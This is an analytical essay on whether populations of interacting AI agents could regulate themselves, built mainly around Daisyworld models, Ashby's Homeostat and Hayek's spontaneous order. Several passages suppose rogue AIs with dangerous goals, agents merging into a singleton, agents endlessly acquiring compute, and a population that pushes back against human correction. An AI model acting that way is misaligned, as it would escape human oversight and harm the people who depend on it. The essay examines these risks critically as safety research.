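# Can populations of interacting AI systems regulate themselves without designed goals?

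## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Self-regulation in populations of AI agents is the idea that many AI systems, each working on its own task, could keep one another and their shared surroundings within tolerable limits even though nobody designed the population to do so. The idea matters for AI safety because most safety work consists of training, testing and correcting one model at a time. If large populations also correct themselves, some of that correction will happen without developers. If they do not, a population could behave badly even when each model in it behaves well on its own.

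An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps. Today it is usually built on a language model. It might book travel, trade electricity, write and run software, or bargain with another agent over a price. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from a Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, describes a multi-agent system as several such agents that perceive their surroundings, act on their own for a time and may learn. Together the agents can behave in ways that nobody could deduce from any one of them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that alignment, or how well an AI system acts as people intend, can no longer be treated as a property of an isolated model, because it also depends on the environment in which the agent acts. Whether many other agents make that environment safer or more dangerous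 is disputed.

### Many AIs holding one another in check

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) makes the fullest recent case that many AI systems would be safer than one. His published talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, and a companion essay sort AI futures into two kinds. In what he calls AI monotheism, one system improves itself until it controls everything. Writers on AI safety call such a system a singleton. In AI polytheism, many systems of roughly comparable power compete and trade for a long time.

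Polytheism allows repeated trials. A singleton gives its makers one attempt, and if its values are wrong, nobody can fix them afterwards. In a growing population, a flawed system is one among many, and people can learn from it before they build the next. Millidge thinks safety researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if they had needed a method for aligning GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, without having seen anything like it. A few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well. This argument is about human learning, since the developers make the corrections and the population only gives them time to do so.

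Coalitions let the agents themselves correct an imbalance of power. Millidge draws his example from multiplayer strategy games, in which land brings soldiers and soldiers bring more land. Human players usually foresee that this would let the leading empire keep growing, and they combine to stop it. If strengths simply add, a leader with strength 3 beats any one of ten rivals with strength 1 each, but loses to any four of them together. In the talk, he describes this as the difference between being more powerful than anybody and being more powerful than everybody.

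The example has two awkward features. Millidge says human players form these coalitions because they understand the snowball, which the games' built-in opponents do not. The balance therefore depends on the players' foresight, though not on an overseer's. Such games also tend to end with two huge alliances of almost equal strength in what he calls "eternal war", a balance of power that bystanders would be unlikely to choose.

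The talk also contains a version of the claim that needs no foresight. It relies on a form of frequency-dependent selection, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. When a species spreads widely, other species evolve mainly against it, so its advantage shrinks and rarer types with unrelated strategies gain. Millidge calls this the "continuum limit" of coalition politics and cites plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean yet remain very diverse. The mechanism does operate in ecosystems, but it protects variety, and a population of AIs could be as varied as plankton while every type in it neglected human interests.

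Millidge argues that a rogue AI, meaning one with dangerous goals, need not be catastrophic if attack is not much easier than defence and a high enough share of the other AIs are aligned. The majority can then contain the rogue and shut it down, much as societies with a fair number of criminals and sociopaths remain safe to live in. He gives no figure for the share needed or for how much easier attack can be than defence.

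Millidge calls all this highly speculative and acknowledges several problems. Competition could favour AIs that put everything into their own expansion over AIs that spend some effort on people. Opinions could also drift as agents learn from one another, and drift in almost any random direction would take them away from human purposes. Cooperation depends on conditions that AIs may not meet: roughly equal power, gains from trade, ways to police defection, memory and reputation, good communication, and computing power limited enough that simple rules remain more efficient than calculating every case. Agents that cooperate extremely well might even merge into the singleton that the population was meant to prevent. Millidge thinks this is "very possible" and sees no way to reverse it.

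*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on decentralised AI, is more cautious. It lists dangers in both a multipolar world, which has several centres of power, and a unipolar world, which has one. Many powerful AIs would mean wider access to biological and cyber weapons, a constant risk of attempted takeovers, and traps in which each party's self-interest leaves everyone worse off. A single dominant project could permanently lock in one set of values, would be a single point of failure, and might tempt rivals to attack before it succeeded. The essay concludes only that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get, and it proposes remedies for people to build, such as software with strictly isolated parts and AI assistants that negotiate agreements.

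A reader's comment beneath it adds that having more frontier systems raises both the chance that at least one is well aligned and the chance that at least one is badly aligned. With ten independent systems, each with a one-in-ten chance of being badly aligned, the chance of at least one bad system is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, so adding systems helps only if the bad ones can be contained.

### The appeal to spontaneous order

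Economists have a similar hope, for different reasons. Friedrich Hayek spent much of his career studying what he called spontaneous order. *Spontaneous Order* (Sternberg, 2025) defines it as a self-generating, self-adjusting pattern that emerges from the interactions of many dispersed elements without a coordinator. Language and markets are standard examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* repeats his example of tin. When a source of supply disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises. Users economise without needing to know the cause. Where newcomers can enter the market, the higher price also draws in more supply, and the shortage eases even though nobody involved is trying to balance supply and demand.

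Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025), a post on an economics blog, applies this idea to AI. It predicts that millions of agents will buy, sell and strategise with no single AI in charge. As AIs become more capable, the economy they form becomes more complex, so none of them can master it. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* draws on the same tradition. The blog post makes a decent case that no AI will be able to plan the economy, but it does not show that the economy will be safe, since a system that nobody can plan or predict may still be dangerous to live in.

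Hayek's order also developed within a framework, the rule of law, which the encyclopedia compares to a stable ecological niche where people can work out successful strategies. Computer scientists who borrow from Hayek tend to build the framework themselves. *Economy of Minds* (2026) traces this work back to the Hayek Machine, a program by Eric Baum that introduced property rights, accumulated wealth and competition among simple agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes aligning whole groups of agents through markets that people introduce carefully and can steer.

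Kiesling (2026), in *Hayek Had One Agent in Mind. Now There Are Millions*, describes a simulation by Imas and Krishnan of a market without the frame. The AI agents developed no price mechanism of their own, and when every participant used an agent, congestion cut welfare by 88 per cent. Most of the gains returned once the market had a price mechanism. Kiesling takes this as a vindication of Hayek, and it does support him on the usefulness of prices. The result fits at least as well with the claim in Marwala (2026), *The AI Rules Are Being Rewritten By The Players Themselves*, that stable institutions "are never accidental".

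### Why Daisyworld is the test case

Earth scientists had a similar argument over the Gaia hypothesis, which James Lovelock put forward in 1972. It holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth's climate and chemistry in a state that life can tolerate. Critics, including the biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins, objected that this would require organisms to plan or have foresight. Lovelock responded with a model called Daisyworld, whose equations appear in *Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983). Daisyworld is an imaginary planet under a slowly brightening star, where dark daisies warm their surroundings and light daisies cool them. As the star brightens, the light daisies spread, and the planet stays close to the temperature at which daisies grow best, although no daisy aims for that result. Watson and Lovelock warned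 that they were modelling a fictional world and not the Earth, so the model shows that regulation without foresight is possible, but not that it is common.

The claim about AI populations meets the same objection, that nothing would make millions of agents with unrelated tasks keep the whole population in order. The reply is that nothing has to, because order results from each agent acting for its own reasons. Daisyworld is a working model of this kind of regulation. Its assumptions are all explicit, and modellers have spent four decades changing them to see when the regulation disappears.

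The Daisyworld model assumes that each daisy changes the temperature in the same direction around itself and across the planet, so whatever selection favours in an individual plant is tied directly to the global effect. Wood, Ackland and colleagues (2008) point this out in their review, *Daisyworld*, and call it a special case that is not particularly prevalent in the real world. An AI agent may benefit from a behaviour that does not help the surroundings it shares with other agents.

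### Regulation and its near relatives

Regulation means keeping a variable within limits by responding to disturbances in a way that opposes them. The variable must be something definite, such as a temperature, a price, or the share of agents that break a rule. Forcing is outside pressure on the variable, such as the brightening star. In negative feedback, a change sets off effects that reduce it, while in positive feedback, which isn't necessarily good, the effects enlarge the change, as when a bigger empire wins more land.

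Homeostasis is regulation that keeps a system within the range in which its members can live. The word comes from physiology. *Modeling structural change in spatial system dynamics* (2014) quotes Walter Cannon, who in 1929 applied it to the ability of living beings to maintain their own stability. *Homeostasis and Health* (Bich and Menatti, 2025) gives a similar general definition, in which a system resists perturbations by keeping some of its variables within a narrow range. The concept also applies beyond organisms. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby built a device, the Homeostat, whose interacting components kept a set of "essential variables" within critical limits when disturbed from outside. *The Daisystat* (Dyke, 2010) describes a model similar to both Ashby's machine and Daisyworld.

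The set point is the value near which the loop keeps the variable, whether or not anyone chose it. A household thermostat has one on its dial. Lovelock (1989) wrote that the Daisyworld thermostat "has no set point", meaning that the temperature settles where the effect of the daisies on temperature balances the effect of temperature on the daisies. Weber and Robinson (2004), in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, call the daisies' optimal temperature the set point. Both descriptions are right, because the planet has no dial but its temperature depends on the optimum that the modeller wrote into the growth curve. According to Weber and Robinson, homeostasis disappears when the daisies can adapt that optimum. In an AI population, the set point would be the conditions under which the agents do best, which might have little to do with the conditions that suit people.

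Some philosophers of biology would not call what happens in Daisyworld "regulation". Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015), in *Biological regulation*, reserve the word for systems with a distinct controlling part that acts on the rest. When the parts only respond to one another and the network as a whole compensates for a disturbance, they call it dynamic stability. They acknowledge a broader usage, in which a system regulates whenever it keeps some variable constant despite outside fluctuations. The broader usage suits the question about AI because the claim is that the population needs no controller. The strict usage would make that claim false by definition, however such populations behave. "Self-regulating" then means, as it does for Lenton and Lovelock (2001), that the regulation is internal to the system.

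Even the broad definition excludes many systems that look similar, such as a dead planet. Lovelock describes the atmospheres of Mars and Venus as close to the steady state that chemistry and physics produce without life. Such a planet is in equilibrium, since what flows in balances what flows out. It can also be stable, meaning that it returns to the same state after a brief shock. For example, a surface that becomes too warm radiates more heat and cools again. But if the star brightens permanently, the temperature settles at a higher value. The extra radiation is a negative feedback, so a system needs more than feedback to meet the definition. Its members must add a response that keeps the variable closer to its old value than physics alone would.

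Persistence means only that something lasts, which can happen without regulation. A firm may dominate a market for fifty years because it owns the only harbour, while prices, quality and wages vary freely. If the firm cuts its prices whenever a rival appears and raises them once the rival has gone, the regulated variable is its market share, even though customers would prefer that share to fall.

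Predator and prey populations rise and fall in cycles. More hares feed more lynxes, which eat more hares until the lynxes starve and the hares recover. This is negative feedback with a delay. In the simplest equations for it, neither population settles, and a shock moves both to a larger or smaller cycle with no tendency to return to the old one. The populations stay bounded, but nothing holds them near a particular value, and a real population can go extinct at the bottom of a large cycle. Lovelock's model of daisies, rabbits and foxes was unstable and chaotic without feedback from the environment but stable with it.

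A test that sorts these cases is to disturb the system and compare it with the same system with the feedback cut. The disturbance should include a lasting push as well as a brief shock, since the dead planet recovers from the shock and would pass. Write Δx(on) for the distance that the variable moves under a lasting push with the feedback working, and Δx(off) for the distance that it moves under the same push with the feedback cut. Then

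R = |Δx(on)| / |Δx(off)|

equals 1 if the response makes no difference, falls towards 0 as regulation becomes stronger, and exceeds 1 if the feedback amplifies the disturbance. If a brighter star would warm a planet by 20 degrees with its plant cover frozen, and by 2 degrees with the cover free to change, R is 0.1.

Daisyworld research has made this kind of comparison from early on. Lovelock plotted the temperature of a lifeless planet beside that of the inhabited one, and Wood and colleagues give the temperature without daisies its own symbol in their equations. Lovelock also simulated the sudden death of half the daisies or more, and the model recovered once the perturbation ended. For AI agents, a researcher might cut the feedback by hiding from each agent what the others do, or by fixing its behaviour so that it cannot adapt. Such tests are needed because watching an orderly population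 does not show whether the agents keep it orderly or whether nothing has disturbed it yet.

### What "without designed goals" can mean

"Without designed goals" can mean three things. The population as a whole may have no goal, in that nobody gave it a target and no part of it contains one. The parts may also have no goals of their own, like the daisies in Daisyworld. Or the parts may have goals that do not aim at regulation. Hayek's tin users, for example, want tin at a good price, and the orderly market is a by-product.

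Unlike daisies, AI agents have goals, because developers train them towards some kinds of behaviour and users give them instructions. In December 2025 Darius and colleagues wrote that no software agent yet set its own goals without some overall goal that its developers had determined beforehand. A population of these agents can still lack a goal for the whole, and its members' goals can concern something other than regulating the population. The AI claim is therefore closer to Hayek's market than to Daisyworld, and evidence from Daisyworld applies to it only to the extent that feedback, rather than the absence of purpose, produces the regulation.

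The distinction also divides Millidge's arguments. Coalitions against a leader qualify as undesigned regulation, because the balance results from each member seeking its own power. Containment of a rogue agent by an aligned majority qualifies less clearly, because developers gave the majority the values that lead them to act against the rogue. If developers also told agents to police their neighbours, regulation would be a designed goal, and any success would be evidence for design. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* concerns only designed regulation, because it treats homeostasis as something to model in an agent's own goals, not as an outcome of many agents interacting.

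### The argument in five premises

Nobody appears to have carefully worked out the comparison between Daisyworld and AI populations. Orange Pill Wiki's *Daisyworld*, an anonymous web page, extends the model's logic to markets and AI in one sentence, and later raises the fair question of whether the analogy holds when the components can model the system they inhabit. In his book *Novacene*, excerpted in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), Lovelock argued that intelligent machines will at first need organic life to keep the Earth cool and so will not go to war with it. His argument leaves open how the machines would restrain one another. Dyke (2009) thought Daisyworld's control system was potentially applicable to robots, but that is a matter of engineering a controller. In a forum thread, *Have you read Drexler's CAIS proposal?*, a commenter used plankton rather than daisies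 to ask whether people and many superintelligent agents might coexist.

The argument below is therefore a reconstruction. It lists what would have to be true for a population of AI agents to do what the daisies do, and for people to benefit.

1. Dependence: the agents depend on something that they jointly alter.
2. Opposing response: when that thing drifts, the types or behaviours that push it back gain.
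3. Durability: selection, learning and copying do not remove that response.
4. Survival of the transition: the system reaches the regulated state, and stays within its limits, before it collapses.
5. Fit with human needs: what the system holds steady is what people need.

Daisies clearly meet the dependence condition, because they die if the planet freezes. It is less obvious what an AI agent depends on. It could be shared computing capacity, or people's willingness to keep using agents. But an agent that processes invoices may run exactly as before while fraud spreads around it, in which case it won't respond to the fraud.

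A response regulates a system only if it reduces a disturbance rather than adding to it. Darius and colleagues illustrate both cases with language model training. When models learn from web text that other models wrote, errors compound and quality declines, but quality can hold if people correct the text first. The stabilising feedback in this example depends on people, which suggests that a population of agents could depend on correction from outside.

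Millidge worries that competition could keep self-regulation from lasting. Agents that help to contain rogues put themselves at some disadvantage, while agents that don't help are just as safe. Biologists call the second type a cheat. Millidge's argument from repeated trials assumes that people will survive the transition, since they can learn from a flawed system only if they can still build another after it fails.

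A population that meets all four conditions (dependence, opposing response, durability and survival of the transition) would regulate itself. None of them guarantees fit with human needs, and the strategy-game alliances in permanent war could satisfy all four. Regulation without that fit might well be worse than none, because a population that holds itself near a state harmful to people would respond to human attempts at correction as it does to any other disturbance, by pushing the variable back.

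## How Daisyworld holds its temperature without a goal

Daisyworld satisfies the first two premises, dependence and opposing response, with a few equations simple enough to solve on a calculator. Watson and Lovelock published them in 1983, and the version below follows the review by Wood and colleagues. The planet is grey and cloudless, with almost no greenhouse effect. Water and nutrients are plentiful, so only temperature affects how fast the daisies grow. Temperature in turn depends only on the star's brightness and the colour of the ground.

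### The equations

Let b be the share of the planet's surface under black daisies, w the share under white daisies, and x = 1 − b − w the share that is bare. The two kinds of cover change over time as follows:

db/dt = b [x β(Tb) − γ]

dw/dt = w [x β(Tw) − γ]

Here γ is the death rate, a constant 0.3. Tb and Tw are the temperatures of the ground under each type of daisy, and β is the growth rate at that temperature. Multiplying β by x slows growth as bare ground runs out. Suppose half the planet is bare and a stand of daisies is at its best temperature, where β equals 1. The stand grows at a rate of 0.5 and dies at a rate of 0.3, so it expands at a net rate of 0.2. Once only 30 per cent of the planet is bare, growth only balances death even at the best temperature, so daisies can't cover more than 70 per cent of the surface for long.

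The growth rate follows an upside-down parabola:

β(T) = 1 − (T − 22.5)² / 17.5²

Daisies grow only between 5 and 40°C, and they grow fastest at 22.5°C. The growth rate is 0.49 at both 10°C and 35°C, which are equally far from the 22.5°C peak. Black and white daisies have the same growth curve and differ only in colour, so neither type is adapted to heat or cold.

Colour matters through albedo, the fraction of light that a surface reflects. Black daisies have an albedo of 0.25, bare ground 0.5 and white daisies 0.75. The planet's albedo is the average by area:

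A = 0.25b + 0.5x + 0.75w

The planet absorbs whatever light it does not reflect, and it radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. In balance, the two are equal:

S L (1 − A) = σT⁴

T is the planet's average temperature in kelvin, where 273 K is 0°C. L is the star's luminosity, with 1 as the reference value. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and S is 917 watts per square metre. Wood and colleagues note that this is much more than the average sunlight on Earth, which needs less because it reflects less light and has a greenhouse effect to warm it.

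Local temperatures complete the model:

Tb⁴ = T⁴ + q(A − 0.25)

Tw⁴ = T⁴ + q(A − 0.75)

Ground darker than the planet's average is warmer than average, and lighter ground is cooler. The constant q, 2.06 × 10⁹ K⁴, measures how much of the absorbed heat stays where it lands. If q were zero, heat would spread perfectly, so both types of daisy would have the same temperature and grow equally fast however bright the star was. If q were at its physical maximum, no heat would move, and the temperature of each patch of daisies would depend only on the star and the patch's own colour. Regulation by two coexisting types fails at both extremes. It requires a daisy's colour to affect its own temperature more than the planet's, while still affecting the planet's.

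### Why the two stands keep fixed temperatures

In a steady state neither kind of cover changes. If both types are alive, the brackets in the two growth equations must both be zero:

x β(Tb) = γ and x β(Tw) = γ

The bare ground x is the same for both types, and so is the death rate, so the growth rates must be equal: β(Tb) = β(Tw). A parabola takes the same value at two points only if they lie equally far on either side of its peak. The two stands cannot have the same temperature, because black ground absorbs more light. The only possibility left is

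Tb − 22.5 = 22.5 − Tw

Watson and Lovelock derived this symmetry in their original paper using a linear approximation to the heat equations. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Saunders used the symmetry to solve the full model exactly.

The size of the gap follows from subtracting one local temperature equation from the other:

Tb⁴ − Tw⁴ = q(0.75 − 0.25) = 1.03 × 10⁹

The equation no longer contains the planet's temperature, its albedo or the star's luminosity. If Tb is 295.5 + d and Tw is 295.5 − d, where 295.5 K is 22.5°C, the left side is very nearly 8 × 295.5³ × d, which makes d almost exactly 5. The black daisies are therefore at 27.5°C and the white daisies at 17.5°C. Both grow at a rate of 1 − 5²/17.5² = 0.918. Bare ground covers 0.3/0.918 = 0.327 of the planet, and daisies cover the remaining 0.673.

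None of these numbers depends on the star's brightness. As long as both types of daisy survive, a brighter star changes only the proportions of black and white.

### A living planet and a lifeless one

To find the proportions, write C for SL/σ and put the known value of Tb into the energy balance. The result is

A = (C − Tb⁴ − 0.25q) / (C − q)

At a luminosity of 1, C is 1.617 × 10¹⁰ and Tb⁴ is 8.15 × 10⁹, so the albedo is 0.532. White cover must therefore exceed black cover by 0.127. The two add up to 0.673, so white daisies cover 0.40 of the planet and black daisies 0.27. The average temperature is 22.0°C. The same steps give the other rows of this table. The lifeless planet in the table is bare ground with an albedo of 0.5.

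| Luminosity | Black cover | White cover | Living planet | Lifeless planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 24.7°C | 10.6°C |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 22.0°C | 26.9°C |
| 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 20.2°C | 40.9°C |

(Saunders's formula, which has rounded coefficients, gives temperatures up to a degree higher for the living planet.) The star's output rises by half from the top row to the bottom. Over that range, the lifeless planet's temperature rises by 30 degrees, from that of a chilly spring day to one at which no daisy grows, while the living planet cools by 4.5 degrees.

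The ratio R measures this regulation by dividing how far a variable moves with its feedback working by how far it moves with the feedback cut. If the areas covered by daisies were fixed at their values for a luminosity of 1, raising the luminosity to 1.2 would warm the planet by 13.8 degrees, to 35.7°C. When the daisies can spread and shrink, the planet cools by 1.8 degrees instead, so R is about 0.13.

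This cooling happens because white daisies replace black ones as the star brightens. Ground covered by black daisies stays at 27.5°C, ground covered by white daisies at 17.5°C, and bare ground, by the same equations, at about 22.6°C, so each replacement lowers the planet's average. At a luminosity of 1.2, for example, black daisies cover 0.10 of the planet, white daisies cover 0.57, and 0.33 is bare, which gives an average of roughly 20°C. Daisyworld therefore holds the temperature of each stand of daisies constant, while the planet's average is only approximately constant.

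White daisies can keep replacing black ones only while some black ones remain. According to Saunders, both types survive at luminosities from 0.75 to 1.38, while solving the equations above directly gives 0.74 to 1.36. Below that range the planet has only black daisies, and above it only white ones. As luminosity rises across the range, the living planet cools from 26 to 19°C, while a lifeless one would warm from 5 to 51°C.

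### Rein control

The system settles where the two growth rates are equal, and it returns there after a disturbance because the two stands are on opposite sides of their optimum temperature. The white stand reflects more sunlight, which keeps it below the optimum at 17.5°C, so warming speeds its growth. The black stand absorbs more, which keeps it above the optimum at 27.5°C, so warming slows its growth. If the planet warms a little, white cover expands and black cover shrinks, and both changes cool the planet. If the planet cools a little, both changes reverse and warm it. This requires no information about the planet's average temperature, because each type grows faster or slower according to the temperature of its own patch.

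The physiologist Manfred Clynes introduced the term rein control for this kind of arrangement in 1969. A rein can only pull, so steering a horse both ways takes two. Wood and colleagues give the example of a heater, which can hold a room at 22.5°C only if the outside is always colder. If the outside may also be hotter, the room needs a cooler as well. Two hormones control blood sugar in the same way, with insulin lowering it and glucagon raising it. Saunders worked out the mathematics of that case, and Boyle (2025) reports in *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* that the Gaia hypothesis inspired him to do so.

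Daisyworld's two reins, the black and white daisies, also compete for the same bare ground, so when one type spreads, the other has less room. Wood and colleagues call this antagonistic rein control. It can remove the steady error that simpler controllers leave. For instance, a heater whose output rises as the room gets colder keeps running only if the room stays slightly cold. In Daisyworld, the black and white stands return to exactly 27.5°C and 17.5°C, respectively, under any luminosity that both types can survive.

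### How much depends on the details

Inman Harvey built a simpler version in 2004 to find out. He gave each type of daisy its own bed, so the two no longer competed for ground, simplified the flow of heat, and replaced the parabola with a pointed growth curve shaped like a witch's hat. The temperature still stayed near the optimum, but it now rose slightly as the star brightened. The odd cooling therefore comes from the particular equations used in 1983, while the regulation persists even when the model is changed considerably.

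Making individual daisies hardier does not necessarily improve the planet's regulation. In the cut-down model, Dyke and Harvey found in 2006 that a wider range of tolerable temperatures could narrow the range of luminosity over which the planet regulated itself. Near the limits, hardier daisies of the wrong colour survive longer and counteract the type that is correcting the temperature.

The speed at which the star and the planet change matters as well. Watson and Lovelock raised the luminosity in small steps and let the daisies settle completely after each one, which amounts to assuming that the star brightens very slowly. They also let the planet's temperature adjust at once. In 1999, Cynthia Nevison and colleagues let the planet store heat, so that its temperature lagged behind the daisies, and the system oscillated indefinitely. A lag doesn't always have this effect, since a two-dimensional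 model with stored heat that Werner von Bloh and colleagues published in 1997 did not oscillate. In *Exo-Daisy World*, Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024) made the star flicker at random. On average, their planet behaved like the original, but when the daisies tolerated a wide range of temperatures, the fluctuations became much more pronounced at the two ends of the habitable range.

### What happens at the edges

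After the last black daisies die, at a luminosity of about 1.36, only white ones are left, and they can't cool the planet any further. Between luminosities of 1.36 and 1.56, the living planet warms by about 12 degrees, from 19 to 31°C, while a lifeless one would warm by 11. By the test of a lasting push, nothing is regulating the temperature any more, although the planet remains far cooler than it would be without life.

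The white daisies warm along with the planet. At a luminosity of about 1.48 they reach 22.5°C, their best temperature for growth, and cover 70 per cent of the planet, the most the model allows. Beyond that point the feedback changes sign. Warming now slows the growth of the white daisies, so their area shrinks and the planet absorbs more light and warms further. At a luminosity of about 1.56 this warming runs away, the daisies die out, and the planet's temperature jumps from 31 to 62°C.

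Temperature and the total amount of life would have given an observer little warning of the collapse, because life was most abundant, and at its ideal temperature, shortly beforehand. Black daisy cover would have been a better gauge, since it fell from 0.55 at a luminosity of 0.8 to 0.10 at 1.2 while the temperature hardly moved. In a system that works by rein control, the regulated variable is a poor indicator of how much correcting power remains.

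Dimming the star slightly does not bring the daisies back. At a luminosity of 1.3, a bare planet has an average temperature of 47°C. A single white seedling cannot cool the planet, so it would be at about 43°C, above the limit for growth. A planet that still had its daisies would be at 20°C at the same luminosity. White daisies can return only when the luminosity has fallen to about 1.21, even if seeds are always present. Similarly, at the dim end, black daisies first take hold at a luminosity of about 0.71 as the star brightens, but once established, they survive down to about 0.62.

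Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. Dyke (2009), in *The Daisyworld Control System*, describes it as path dependence, meaning that the system's state depends on its history as well as its current input. This is directly relevant to the fourth premise, survival of the transition, because a population may regulate itself well for a long time, collapse after a small further push, and stay collapsed when the push is removed.

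### Ashby's homeostat

Daisyworld cannot try something new once its daisies fail, but Ross Ashby built a machine, the Homeostat, that could. He made it from four decommissioned Royal Air Force bomb-aiming devices and wired each unit to the other three and to itself. As Dyke describes it, each unit multiplied its incoming signals by a set of weights, added them up and subtracted the sum from a target value. It then sent the difference to all four units as its output.

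Each unit's output had an essential range, say from −0.5 to 0.5. While the output stayed in that range, the unit's weights stayed the same. If it left, a switch kept giving the unit new random weights until the output returned. The new weights often drove a neighbour out of its own range, so its weights began changing too. In a simulation by Dyke, disturbing one unit pushed all four out of range. After a period of disorder, they reached a combination of weights that kept every output within limits. Ashby called this ability to find a new stable arrangement ultrastability.

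The search succeeds only if the machine can rearrange itself in at least as many ways as the disturbances require, which is Ashby's law of requisite variety. Its parts must also survive outside their ranges long enough to search. A Homeostat unit gets new weights when it leaves its range, whereas a daisy that stays outside its range dies. Nobody chose the Homeostat's final weights, but Ashby chose the targets, the ranges and the rule for when to search.

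An ordinary thermostat acts to reduce the distance from a target, while an Ashby controller acts to keep a variable away from its limits. Dyke compares the second kind to a drunken academic in a corridor, who holds out both arms and pushes harder against whichever wall is nearer. The academic walks roughly along the centre line without aiming for it. Dyke therefore also defines homeostasis in Daisyworld by its limits, as keeping the temperature between 5 and 40°C, without claiming that it stays at 22.5°C.

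His own model, the Daisystat, combines both ideas. Its population typically has 100 types. Each type does best at a randomly chosen level of a shared resource, and has a randomly chosen effect that raises or lowers that resource. All the types experience the same conditions, so none can improve its own patch. An outside force steadily pushes the resource level up, but the level stays almost constant for long periods, separated by abrupt jumps.

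The resource stays at a given level if the types that do best slightly above it happen to lower the resource overall, and those that do best slightly below it raise it. A rise then favours the types that reverse it. Where these effects are the other way round, any deviation grows until the resource reaches a level that holds. Changes in the population thus move the system to a stable level, as random switches did in the Homeostat. The model needs around 20 types for this to work reliably, another example of requisite variety. But nobody picks the level at which the resource settles, and after a jump it settles at a different one.

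### A Daisyworld in a test tube

All of this is simulation, apart from the Homeostat. *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld* (Maull, Pla Mauri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a living version with two engineered strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Acidity can take the place of temperature because bacterial growth plotted against pH, the usual scale of acidity, gives roughly the same upside-down parabola as the daisies' growth curve. Both strains would grow best at the same pH. An added gene would make one strain produce lactic acid, which lowers the pH, and a different gene would make the other produce ammonia, which raises it. The strains would live together in a vessel with a constant inflow of nutrients and outflow of cells.

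In the model, the pH in the vessel stays around 7 while the pH of the external input varies from about 3 to 12. The base-producing strain dominates when the input is acidic and the acid-producing strain when it is alkaline. Each cell makes its product at a constant rate, so only the numbers of the two strains respond. The Santa Fe Institute's *Life as a planetary regulator* (2024), which announced the project, described the strains as detecting acidity and counteracting it, but the published model contains no such sensing.

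Maull and colleagues also simulated communities of up to 30 species with random optima and random effects on pH, running 200 communities of each size. Small communities often collapsed or fluctuated chaotically, and both outcomes became rarer as the number of species rose. This agrees with the Daisystat results. The finding warrants some caution because the simulation added a small, steady inflow of every species, which helps a struggling community recover.

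Nobody appears to have built the living version. In February 2024 the institute announced that the team would test the two strains, but *Synthetic Ecosystems*, a review from that November, still called the design a proposal. One difficulty is that the model assumes strong acids and bases, which would harm the bacteria, so Maull and colleagues recommend weaker ones for the experiment. How well those would regulate is an open question.

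Chemists have built a non-living system that regulates itself much as Daisyworld does. *Autonomous and Communicative Microcapsule Systems for Life‐Like Homeostatic pH Regulation*, published in May 2026, describes two kinds of capsule, filled with different enzymes, in one solution. When the experimenters added acid and the pH dropped from about 7 to 4, the capsules containing urease let more material through and produced ammonia, which raised the pH to 8.8 in 45 minutes. At that level the capsules containing esterase became permeable, and the acid they produced lowered the pH again. The two kinds of capsule act as opposing reins in a physical system, but they do not grow or compete, so the experiment supports the control theory but does not test the role of selection.

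### What the modeller supplied

Daisyworld shows that a system can regulate itself without having a goal as a whole. The equations contain no target for the planet's temperature, and a daisy benefits from its effect on the planet only if that effect helps it grow.

Boyle objects, however, that the rein control in Daisyworld has to be built into its assumptions. When the planet is too warm, the type of daisy that spreads is the one that cools it. Natural selection among animals explains why the two hormones that control blood sugar fit together so well, whereas the fit in Daisyworld exists because two scientists chose the colours.

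The objection to the basic model is fair, but some variants need fewer hand-picked settings. Watson and Lovelock modelled a planet on which white clouds formed above the black daisies, so that both types cooled it. The white daisies died out, and the black ones regulated the temperature alone. They cooled the planet until it was on the cold side of their optimum, where every additional daisy slowed the growth of the rest. A brighter star then allowed more daisies, and so more clouds. Regulation therefore depends on a growth curve with a peak, not on two types with opposite effects. In the Daisystat, both optima and effects are random, which answers much of Boyle's complaint about hand-picked colours.

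A peaked curve is a reasonable assumption for living things, since all of them can be too hot or too cold. The assumption is less obvious for AI agents. An agent that always earns more by obtaining more computing capacity has no optimum in the middle, so nothing in its own performance would make it stop obtaining more.

The modeller also supplied an optimum that never moves. Both daisies grow best at 22.5°C under every star, and even in the Daisystat, where the optima differ between types, each type's optimum is fixed. Real organisms, however, adapt to the climate they live in, and developers retrain agents to suit the conditions they meet. If the daisies could adapt to 40°C, they would be under no pressure to cool a planet that drifted to that temperature.

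## Cheats and shifting tolerances: when evolution removes regulation

Selection regulates Daisyworld only because each daisy affects its own patch in the same way that it affects the planet. Wood and colleagues note that evolutionary biologists often criticise the model for this. The original version also has only two kinds of daisy, which never change, so it can't test the durability premise that the opposing response survives selection, learning and copying.

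Later modellers let the daisies evolve. Some daisies stop spending resources on making pigment, some adapt to grow best at whatever temperature prevails, and some change the planet's temperature without changing their own.

### Cheats that save the cost of pigment

Richard Dawkins argued in 1983 that a real Daisyworld would fill with cheats, which would save the energy of making pigment and still enjoy the climate that other daisies maintained. Lovelock answered by adding grey daisies, the same colour as bare ground, and letting them grow 5 per cent faster. Lenton and Lovelock (2001), in *Daisyworld revisited*, measured the effect. With or without the cheats, daisies survived as the star brightened from a luminosity of 0.68 to 1.50. (Their star is slightly stronger at a given luminosity than the one in the equations above, so their upper limit is a little lower.)

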